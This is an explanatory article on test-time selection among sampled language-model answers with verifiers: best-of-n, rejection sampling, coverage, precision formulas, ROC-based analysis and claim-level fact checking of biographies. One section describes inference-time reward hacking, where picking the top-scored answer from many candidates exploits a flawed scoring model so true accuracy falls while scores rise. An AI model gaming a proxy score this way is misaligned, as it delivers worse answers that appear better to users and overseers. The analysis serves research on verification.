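# Choosing among sampled AI answers with a verifier: how cost grows with length, and how capable the verifier must be

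## What does it mean to choose among sampled answers with a verifier?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes a probability for every possible choice, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token; at higher values, it picks less likely tokens more often. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and one may be right and another wrong.

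Choosing among sampled answers uses this variation by drawing several complete answers, comparing or checking them, and returning one. The method needs no further training of the model that writes the answers, called the generator. Researchers classify it as "test-time scaling" or "inference scaling" because it uses extra computation when the model is run. Each complete answer is a candidate, and the process that checks the candidates is the verifier. A verifier can be another language model, the same model with a different prompt, or an ordinary program. It has no access to the reference answer, which would make choosing unnecessary.

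### Four candidates for one question

A shop raises the price of a $200 bicycle by 10 percent and later cuts the new price by 10 percent. What does the bicycle cost now? The right answer is $198, because the cut takes 10 percent of $220. Suppose a generator samples four candidate answers, A to D. A, C and D treat the two changes as cancelling out and end at $200. B subtracts $22 from $220 and ends at $198.

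Majority vote ignores the reasoning and picks the most common final answer. Here it picks $200, by three votes to one, which is wrong. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed this method, also called self-consistency, to replace following the single most likely reasoning path, and reported large gains on all four language models it covered. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the intuition that many routes lead to the correct answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. Mistakes don't scatter on the bicycle question because one is much more tempting than the rest. Majority vote also needs short final answers that a program can compare, which biographies and proofs don't have.

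Best-of-n, or reranking, brings in a verifier. It scores every candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If A to D get 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the system returns B and the three votes for $200 count for nothing. If the verifier had given C 0.95, the system would have returned $200 with the same confidence. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which tests a model that grades written proofs, defines the quality of such a selection as

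$$\mathbb{E}_{S_k \subseteq S_N}[G(m)], \quad m = \arg\max_{s \in S_k} M(s),$$

where $M$ is the verifier's score and $G$ the true grade. In words: take every group of $k$ candidates from a pool of $N$, let the verifier pick its favourite in each group, and average the true grades of the favourites. For the bicycle with $k=2$ there are six pairs. B belongs to three of them and wins each time, so best-of-2 scores one half and best-of-4 scores one. The benchmark in *ProofVerifier* applies the same formula to 18 competition problems with 48 candidate proofs each, 864 proofs in all, every one with a human grade.

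Rejection sampling draws candidates until the verifier accepts one. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects A, accepts B and never generates C or D. It needs a cap on the number of candidates, because a verifier that rejects everything would otherwise keep the generator running forever. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a version in which the verifier scores two candidates and the system samples more, up to a maximum of $k$, only if the verifier judges both wrong. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter verifier checking a 32-billion-parameter generator (Qwen3-32B) reached an accuracy of 0.77 with three quarters of the tokens that majority vote used.

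### What can serve as a verifier

For code, the usual verifier is a suite of unit tests, which runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. These tests can be unreliable. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate. It also found that in CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, some of the solutions the dataset lists as correct failed the tests on 35 of 122 problems.

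A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. It is the strictest verifier available, but a person or model must first write the statement and the proof in its formal language.

A scoring model is a neural network that takes the question and a candidate answer and outputs a number. The one in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) estimates, in a single pass, the probability that a program would pass all its tests. Training uses pairs of one correct and one incorrect program and widens the gap between their scores.

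A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a candidate answer and then gives a verdict, "Correct" or "Incorrect". In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) study general-purpose models prompted to act as generative verifiers.

Checking factual prose calls for evidence from outside the model. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) set out to speed up fact checkers that break a text into atomic claims (short statements that can stand alone) and compare each one with documents from a search.

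### Where the method came from

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the form of best-of-n with a trained verifier that much later work builds on. The team, at OpenAI, collected 8,500 grade-school word problems in a dataset called GSM8K and worked with models of the GPT-3 family, which at that time failed most such problems. The idea of sampling and ranking already existed. They credit Nichols and colleagues, who in 2020 ranked continuations for a storytelling system by the preferences of human workers, and Shen and colleagues, who were applying a similar method to word problems at the same time.

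Their recipe had three steps. They trained a generator on the training problems for two passes. They then sampled 100 solutions to each of those problems and marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. Finally they trained a separate model on these marks to predict the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem the system sampled 100 candidates and returned the one with the highest score. With 6-billion-parameter models in both roles, this slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain about equal to making the model 30 times larger. OpenAI's announcement put the system at 55 percent on problems from the dataset where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60. (Leading models stopped finding GSM8K hard years ago.)

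Some of the secondary results have held up better than the main one. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a very large pool is likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the few top-scored candidates improved accuracy, and with 100 candidates it worked best to use the top three to five. When they varied the sizes of the two models separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They guessed that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a small verifier, but coarse cues that work on one generator's mistakes may not work on another's.

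The generator was trained for only two passes because with more training its solutions became too alike, and the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 100 fell. This matters to every method here because a verifier can't pick a correct solution if none was sampled.

### Coverage and the selection gap

That share is the coverage, also written pass@n: the fraction of questions for which at least one of n candidates is correct. It is the score that a perfect verifier would reach. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing a larger pool of $N$ candidates per question, counting the correct ones, $C_i$ for question $i$, and averaging

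$$1 - \binom{N-C_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

over the questions. The fraction is the chance that $k$ candidates picked from the pool are all wrong. For the bicycle, with one correct candidate in four and $k=2$, coverage is $1 - 3/6$, or one half. Best-of-2 scored the same above because the verifier in the example ranked B first. Majority vote over all four candidates scores zero while coverage is one. The difference between coverage and the accuracy of the candidates actually selected is the selection gap.

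Brown and colleagues measured how both quantities change with the number of samples. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style questions. Coverage rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.44 percent at 10,000. They then chose among the samples by majority vote, by best-of-n with a scoring model, and by a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. All three levelled off at around 100 samples.

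This is expected for majority vote, since a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples will never be the most common one. The scoring model failed too, but most of the rare correct answers seem to have come from sound reasoning rather than luck, which a better verifier could have used to identify them. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and judged the reasoning sound in over 90 percent of them, including most of those from problems that the answering model rarely got right.

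The plateau disappears when tests select the answer. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. But the same tests both selected and graded the answers, so the selection gap was zero by construction. A programmer with a new bug report may not have such tests yet.

*Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025) reports the size of the gap for somewhat newer models, with 100 samples per question. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, MATH500 is a subset of MATH, and MMLU Pro is a test of college-level knowledge.

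| Generator | Benchmark | Coverage | Majority vote | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA Diamond | 82.8% | 45.5% | 37.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 98.6% | 82.3% | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU Pro | 92.0% | 74.4% | 17.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA Diamond | 95.2% | 30.7% | 64.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 99.2% | 69.8% | 29.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU Pro | 89.0% | 56.5% | 32.5 points |

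On GPQA Diamond, the larger model's first sample was right 42.9 percent of the time, and taking 99 more samples and a majority vote added 2.6 points. The full paper, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, gives slightly different figures in its August 2026 revision (81.0 percent coverage and 47.4 percent by majority vote). In it, a weighted combination of many verifiers reached 72.1 percent, closing much of the large gap between majority voting and coverage.

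Some of this coverage comes from guessing, though. In the table, the weaker model has the higher coverage on GPQA Diamond, 95.2 against 82.8 percent, which makes no sense as a measure of scientific knowledge. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would cover practically all of them in 100 tries. A model that varies its answers therefore covers more questions than one that keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

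Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, found a milder form of the same problem on MATH, where answers are free-form but often small whole numbers. Llama-3-70B reached 97 percent coverage with 1,000 attempts per problem, but listing the 1,000 most common answers from the training set, without reading the question, reached 73 percent. They also checked ten correct answers from a much weaker model, Pythia-12B, and found faulty reasoning behind nine of them. Coverage on short-answer benchmarks is best taken as a generous upper bound on the share of problems a model can solve by sound reasoning.

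Selection also has little to add when the pool already holds plenty of strong solutions. *HSRM* (2026), which trains a scoring model on the internal activations of language models, reports smaller benefits in such settings on MATH500.

The selection gap depends on the generator and the questions as well as the verifier. Describing the verifier alone requires two rates. The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. If a verifier accepts B and C in the bicycle example, its correct acceptance rate is one out of one and its false acceptance rate is one out of three. Neither rate means much alone, because a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect correct acceptance rate but is useless. Zhou and colleagues, like many others, call the first rate the true positive rate. Instead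 of the second, they report the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier rejects and would be two thirds here.

### Two objections

One objection to using a verifier is that checking takes more work the longer a candidate is, and best-of-n repeats that work for each of n candidates. Fact checkers that go claim by claim can take more than 100 seconds on a single answer, according to Rajendhran and colleagues; at that speed, checking 16 candidates one after another would take almost half an hour. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that beating majority vote can require 10 to 128 times the computation per question. But writing a longer answer also takes more work, so the objection matters only if the work of checking grows faster than the work of writing, or if spending the same money on a stronger generator or more samples would improve accuracy more.

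The other objection is that a verifier less capable than the generator will miss the generator's errors. People who raise this objection can mean quite different things by "capable".

On the most demanding reading, the verifier must match the generator's solving accuracy, meaning that it must answer at least as many questions of that kind correctly by itself. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows theoretically that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed to measure the model's average performance by more than half. This result doesn't show that a verifier must match the generator to pick the best of four answers to one question, because a model that solves fewer questions overall may still solve that one.

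On a narrower reading, the verifier must be able to solve the particular question it is checking, however well it does on average. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade answers to mathematics, reasoning and finance questions, then compared its grades with those of human annotators. The agreement score was 0.46 on questions that GPT-4o had itself answered correctly and 0.21 on those it had not. When they gave GPT-4o a human-written reference answer, agreement on the questions it had failed rose to 0.67. This is good evidence that being able to solve a question helps a verifier check answers to it, but it doesn't show that the ability is necessary, since the questions a model gets wrong may also be the ones where errors are hardest to spot.

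On the least demanding reading, the verifier only has to recognise errors in a candidate and accept sound work. Zhou and colleagues point to factorisation, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them is trivial. Similarly, a small model that would answer $200 if asked the bicycle question directly may still reject candidate A when it reaches a line that gives 10 percent of $220 as $20. Average solving accuracy would not reveal this ability, so an experiment designed to detect it has to record, for each question, whether the verifier could have solved the problem itself.

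## How much can an imperfect verifier improve the result?

Whether or not a verifier could solve a question itself, its effect on the result depends on the generator's single-sample accuracy $p$ (the chance that one candidate is correct), the verifier's correct acceptance rate $a$ and its false acceptance rate $f$.

Suppose a generator with $p = 0.4$ writes 1,000 candidates, 400 correct and 600 wrong. A verifier with $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ accepts 360 of the correct ones and 180 of the wrong ones. Of the 540 it accepts, 67 percent are correct. This share is the precision of acceptance, and the same count in symbols is

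$$P = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}.$$

If $f$ rises to 0.83, the verifier still accepts 360 correct candidates, but it also accepts 498 wrong ones. Precision drops to 42 percent, so the verifier is barely worth running.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{f}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. In the example, the odds start at 2 to 3. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, while a ratio of 0.9/0.83, or about 1.08, hardly changes them. Harder questions need a stricter verifier. Getting from $p = 0.4$ to 90 percent takes a ratio of 13.5, so a verifier with $a = 0.9$ could accept at most one in 15 wrong candidates. Getting there from $p = 0.1$ takes a ratio of 81, so the same verifier could accept at most about one in 90.

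Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference $P - p$ the verifier gain. It is 27 points in the first case above and 2 in the second. It is zero when $a = f$, and negative if the verifier accepts wrong candidates more often than correct ones. The gain also depends on $p$. A likelihood ratio of 3 adds 15 points at $p = 0.1$, 27 at $p = 0.4$ and only 6 at $p = 0.9$. The gain on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another. Lu and colleagues found that it also varies with how closely the generator and verifier are related.

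Precision depends on $a$ and $f$ only through their ratio, so a verifier can reject many good answers and still have high precision. If a stricter setting halves $a$ to 0.45 but cuts $f$ to 0.03, the likelihood ratio rises to 15 and precision to 91 percent. However, the average number of candidates until the first acceptance, $1/(pa + (1-p)f)$, also rises from about 2 to about 5.

Real judges can be much more lenient than this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed eight language models' verdicts on answers to MATH-500 questions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. On average, the judges accepted 93 percent of the correct answers but also 51 percent of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Taking the majority of nine verdicts didn't help, because both rates rose slightly and the ratio fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight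 judges, and more votes on such an answer only confirm the mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and taking nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7 percent.

### Why more samples cannot pass the ceiling

Rejection sampling returns a random draw from the candidates that the verifier accepts. More sampling makes it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but it doesn't change the mix of right and wrong among the accepted candidates. If $s = pa + (1-p)f$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a given candidate, the chance of returning a correct answer within $n$ attempts is

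$$P \times \left[1 - (1-s)^n\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one candidate gets through. It approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and the whole expression approaches $P$. Iyengar proves this for candidates sampled independently, counting a question with no accepted candidate as a failure. For the verifier with $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, and $p = 0.4$, the numbers are:

| Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy with the verifier |
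|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 53% |
| 5 | 92% | 65% |
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

With a single candidate, the verifier makes the result worse, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other candidate to use. Iyengar also found this with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real programming issues. Filtering one attempt per issue through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

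When $n$ is small, a verifier with a very low $f$ performs almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer. The loss compared with such a verifier is at most $n(1-p)f$. If $f$ is 1 percent, this bound is under 4 percentage points with four candidates, but with 400 it is too loose to be useful.

This analysis applies to one question at a time. Using the formula with $a$ and $f$ computed over every candidate in a benchmark can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose there is an easy question with $p = 0.9$ and a hard one with $p = 0.1$, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of candidates for the easy question and 10 percent for the hard one, whether they are right or wrong. Pooled over equal numbers of candidates, it accepts 82 percent of the correct ones and 18 percent of the wrong ones. Its pooled precision is 82 percent, against a single-sample accuracy of 50 percent, so it looks excellent.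 But within each question, acceptance carries no information about whether an answer is correct. Even with unlimited resampling, the system is right 90 percent of the time on the easy question and 10 percent on the hard one, so its average accuracy stays at 50 percent.

Pooling also overstates the precision of a verifier that has the same likelihood ratio on both questions. If that ratio is 3, precision is 96 percent on the easy question and 25 percent on the hard one, so the average is 61 percent, while the pooled formula gives 75 percent.

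Iyengar measured this error on GPQA by comparing the predicted and actual gains from using nine judge verdicts instead of one. With 64 candidates per question, the gain predicted from pooled rates was 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. A prediction that used each question's own candidates and acceptance rates was 4.6 points.

The same caution applies to the verifier gain of Lu and colleagues, which they compute over whole datasets. They compared it with the results of actual rejection sampling for 144 pairs of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per question, and the correlation was stronger at ten attempts than at three. This is good support for using verifier gain to rank pairs of models, but weaker support for the size of the predicted gains, since the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were doubled.

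### Weak generators and incomplete tests

Researchers can measure the ceiling directly on programming problems by using one set of tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to judge correctness. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, did this with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and judged correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The models ranged from small open ones such as Code Llama 7B to GPT-4o.

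One task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A program by an older model, CodeGen-6B, returned them but also cut off their decimals. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. If a generator tends to make this mistake, sampling more programs will produce more incorrect ones that pass these tests.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have a higher false positive rate, by which they mean the share of programs passing the original tests that are wrong. This is $1 - P$, not $f$. It fell almost linearly as the model's single-sample accuracy rose. For several weaker models, the precision $P$ was lower than GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so no amount of resampling with these tests could raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

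The false acceptance rate shows the opposite trend. Iyengar reanalysed the released samples and found that $f$ rose with the generator's accuracy on HumanEval, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, although the two results concern different rates and have opposite signs. The two results can both be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10 percent of the time with $f = 0.015$, a strong one is right 85 percent of the time with $f = 0.31$, and the tests pass every correct program. Precision is then 88 percent for the weak model and 95 percent for the strong one. The tests catch nearly all of the weak model's errors, but the weak model makes so many that a larger share of its accepted programs are wrong.

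The ceiling depends on the tests as much as on the models. The gap between weak and strong models came largely from tasks with poor tests, and precision was below 90 percent on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis. A proof checker, with $f$ close to zero, would put the ceiling near 100 percent for any generator that sometimes finds a proof. But people wrote the HumanEval and MBPP tests, and a programmer who has to rely on a model's tests may get worse ones.

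### When a wrong answer costs something

A program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program, but so far we have counted the two the same. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a reward of 1, an accepted wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and no accepted program a reward of 0. They then replayed the HumanEval samples in 1,000 random orders to see how the average reward changed with the permitted number of attempts. The best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though sampling more programs carried no penalty.

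Later attempts can be worse than earlier ones, even though each is an independent draw, because easy tasks tend to drop out early. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B in which 58 percent of the tasks are easy, with a chance $p = 0.87$ of a correct program on each attempt, and the rest are hard, with $p = 0.13$. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first attempt has a 56 percent chance of producing an accepted correct program and an 11 percent chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If the tests reject it, there is an 83 percent chance that the task is hard, and the chances for the second attempt are 26 and 19 percent. If the tests reject that too, the chances for the third are 15 and 21 percent. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average,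 so it's better to stop after two.

Returning an accepted answer is worth $P - c(1-P)$ on average, where $P$ is the precision and $c$ is the penalty for an error. This is positive only if $P$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 50 percent for $c = 1$ and 80 percent for $c = 4$. Precision on the hard tasks in this model is 37 percent, so they are not worth answering even when $c = 1$. If $c$ is above about 5, even the first attempt has a negative average value over all tasks, and the best policy is not to use the generator.

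The reward falls here only because of the penalty for errors. Without it, accuracy rises to a ceiling and stays there. Stroebl and colleagues don't offer evidence on how large the penalty should be in any real use, and the best number of attempts depends heavily on its size. The best number also varied between models in a way they couldn't explain. Errors among the accepted programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models.

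### When the highest score is the wrong one

Best-of-n can do something worse than level off. Its accuracy can fall as $n$ grows, with no penalty for errors at all.

A verifier that gives scores doesn't have a single pair of rates. Each threshold gives its own $a$ and $f$, and plotting $a$ against $f$ for all thresholds gives the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). A strict threshold lies near the origin, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, and a lax one lies at the top right, where it accepts almost everything. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that on a given question the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-n depends only on $p$ and this curve. If $T(F)$ is the correct acceptance rate at false acceptance rate $F$, best-of-n has accuracy

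$$1 - n(1-p)\int_0^1 \left[(1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F))\right]^{n-1} dF.$$

The bracket is the chance that a random candidate scores below the threshold corresponding to $F$. Raising it to the power $n-1$ gives the chance that all the other candidates do, so the integral adds up the ways a wrong candidate can outscore all the others. For a perfect verifier, $T(F) = 1$ everywhere and the formula reduces to $1 - (1-p)^n$, which is coverage.

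If the curve starts smoothly from the origin, both methods have the same limit, given by the precision formula with the likelihood ratio $a/f$ replaced by the slope of the curve at the origin. The limit therefore depends on how strongly the verifier's very highest scores indicate a correct answer, not on how it scores ordinary candidates.

Best-of-n can become less accurate as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the earlier verifier, with $a = 0.9$, $f = 0.3$ and $p = 0.4$, scores 90 percent of correct candidates "high" and the rest "low". It scores 70 percent of wrong candidates "low", 25 percent "high" and 5 percent "extremely high", perhaps because those 5 percent are long and confident in a style that it overrates. A system that returns a random candidate scoring "high" or better still has an accuracy ceiling of 67 percent. Best-of-n instead returns the candidate with the top score,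 breaking ties at random. Its accuracy is 53 percent with two candidates and 60 percent with four, but falls to 43 percent with 16 and 10 percent with 64. Only 3 in 100 candidates are wrong and score "extremely high", but a pool of 64 has about an 86 percent chance of containing at least one, in which case best-of-n returns a wrong answer.

Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy can fall like this only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that some higher scores are weaker evidence of correctness than some lower ones. They also show that accuracy at large $n$ can't be predicted from accuracy at small $n$. On one GSM8K question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to three candidates and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, a 32-billion-parameter verifier did better than a 4-billion-parameter one only when there were more than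 a few candidates, so a comparison on two or three would have shown no reason to use the larger one.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, about half of the selections come from the top 1 percent of the generator's score distribution for that question. A defect confined to that range can ruin the selection while barely changing a verifier's average accuracy. The effect of errors there depends on how common large ones are. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error that follows a bell curve, best-of-n keeps improving as candidates are added. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, accuracy levels off above that of a random candidate. Accuracy returns to that of a random candidate only if extreme errors are far more common still, as in a Student-t distribution, because the top score then eventually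 reflects luck. It can fall even lower if the worst candidates also get the noisiest scores.

A fall in true quality while the verifier's score keeps rising is usually called inference-time reward hacking, as defined in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy dropped beyond about 400 candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report a steeper drop in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and picked the one that the scoring model OASST ranked highest. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 candidates. On BBH-Hard, a set of mixed reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

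These are small models, and the scoring model was poor. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the scoring model's internal features on typical answers, so that a large prediction error marks an answer as unusual. Choosing the least unusual of 512 answers, ignoring the score, gave 80.3 percent accuracy on GSM8K and 22.1 percent on BBH-Hard. Because ignoring the verifier worked so much better than using it, the experiment is evidence about bad verifiers more than about best-of-n in general. Subtracting the prediction error from the score kept GSM8K accuracy at 81.1 percent with 512 candidates, but BBH-Hard accuracy still fell to 11.0 percent.

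Gui and colleagues looked for cases where accuracy falls as candidates are added, using public data with 32 answers per question that covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. They found few, all in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none of four scoring models showed a clear fall on MATH-500 or GSM8K when given both question and answer. When one of them was given only the answer, its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at four candidates and had dropped 6 points by 256. The drop largely disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unfamiliar input format seems a better explanation than the missing information.

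Iyengar's data contain a related failure in which the same score works on one benchmark and not on another. Taking the answer with the highest combined score from Weaver, the system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, gave 86 to 93 percent on MATH-500, well above selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA it gave about 43 percent, less than a single judge's verdict did. (The much better Weaver result on GPQA Diamond came from a newer generator and a different selection of questions.)

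One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones a greater chance, so one overrated candidate no longer wins every time. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates. The method helped modestly, and no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task success. Too much randomness also discards useful information in the scores.

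A simpler remedy is to sample less. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) found that across 185 sets of scored answers, the typical best-of-n curve was within about 3 points of its highest value by the tenth candidate. The curves for single questions varied widely, though, ranging on MATH500 from near 0 to near 1 while the benchmark average rose smoothly. Finding the exact best $n$ also takes many samples. For 100 questions and up to 64 candidates each, the paper's most efficient method needed 79,133 generated answers to estimate the whole curve to within about 3 points.

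## How is a long factual answer checked and ranked?

A biography is usually right in some places and wrong in others, unlike the candidates discussed so far, which were either right or wrong. The verifier therefore has to combine many small judgements into one score, which is used to choose among the candidates.

### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a generator writes this about an invented chemist:

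> Elsa Varga was a Hungarian chemist born in Szeged in 1911. She moved to Vienna in 1936, where she discovered the dye Varga blue. The dye became prominent in the textile trade.

A language model first splits the text into atomic claims. Here it might list six: Varga was Hungarian, she was a chemist, she was born in Szeged, she was born in 1911, she moved to Vienna in 1936, and she discovered the dye there. The last sentence is a figure of speech that no search could confirm, so the model should leave it out.

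Each claim must then make sense alone. "She discovered the dye there" is useless as a search query, so the model rewrites it as "Elsa Varga discovered the dye Varga blue in Vienna". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires, among other things, that the rewritten claim keep its original meaning and follow from the original text. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023), rewriting sentences this way before checking them raised the correlation between the best verifier's paragraph scores and human judgements from 0.79 to 0.86.

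The system next searches for evidence on each claim, and a model compares the claim with the passages found. Say a museum page confirms Varga's nationality, profession, birthplace and birth year but dates the move to 1938, and no page mentions where she discovered the dye. Four claims are supported, one is contradicted and one is inconclusive. Many systems label both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", which gives this answer a score of 4 out of 6, or 67 percent.

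In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) defined this share as a measure of factual precision and checked claims against Wikipedia. They scored claims instead of sentences because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. When people did the checking, ChatGPT's biographies scored 58 percent, and those by PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 72 percent. FActScore has no step for resolving pronouns, and it can count a true fact as an error if the person's Wikipedia page omits it.

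SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei et al., 2024) uses Google Search instead. It also rewrites claims to be self-contained and discards irrelevant ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE's relevance filter removed claims worth checking, while its splitter still produced trivial ones such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims about events or states. It uses the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93 percent of comparisons, although they were told to prefer lists with little unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

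An "unsupported" claim is often unverified rather than false. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using search results, 55 percent were supported, fewer than 3 percent were contradicted, and the other 42 percent could not be confirmed or refuted. A verifier built on such labels therefore penalises true but obscure claims as well as invented ones, and may rank an answer higher if it sticks to well-known facts.

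A checker's accuracy also depends on where it looks for evidence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic verdicts on 786 biography claims with those of people who could consult the whole internet. FActScore matched the human verdict on 70 percent of claims and SAFE on 84 percent. The paper's own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and then runs one Google search for any claim still unsupported, matched it on 89 percent.

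### Ranking answers of different lengths

Factual precision alone rewards saying little, since an answer with one safe claim scores 100 percent. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also count how much an answer contains. If $C$ is the number of claims in an answer, $S$ the number supported and $K$ the number of supported claims expected of a complete answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{recall} = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right),$$

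$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The last line is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. If nothing is supported, the score is zero. With $K = 20$, three answers compare like this:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| B | 21 of 25 | 84% | 100% | 0.91 |
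| A with nine guesses added | 14 of 19 | 74% | 70% | 0.72 |

Precision ranks A first, but F1@20 ranks B first because B gives twice as many true facts. In the third row, the score goes up even though five of the nine added guesses are wrong. As long as $S$ is no more than $K$, the formula simplifies to $2S/(C+K)$, and adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For answer A, any guess with more than a one-in-three chance of being supported would raise the expected score. Rewarding such guesses may be tolerable in a list of film credits, but it would be bad for medical advice.

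The ranking also depends on $K$. If $K$ is 11 or less, A beats B. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims across all the tested models for each type of task, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. $K$ therefore measures how much models usually write, not how much the question needs. They acknowledge that F1@K favours long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that one constant for a whole dataset can't capture how many facts each answer should contain, and reports the number of supported claims instead.

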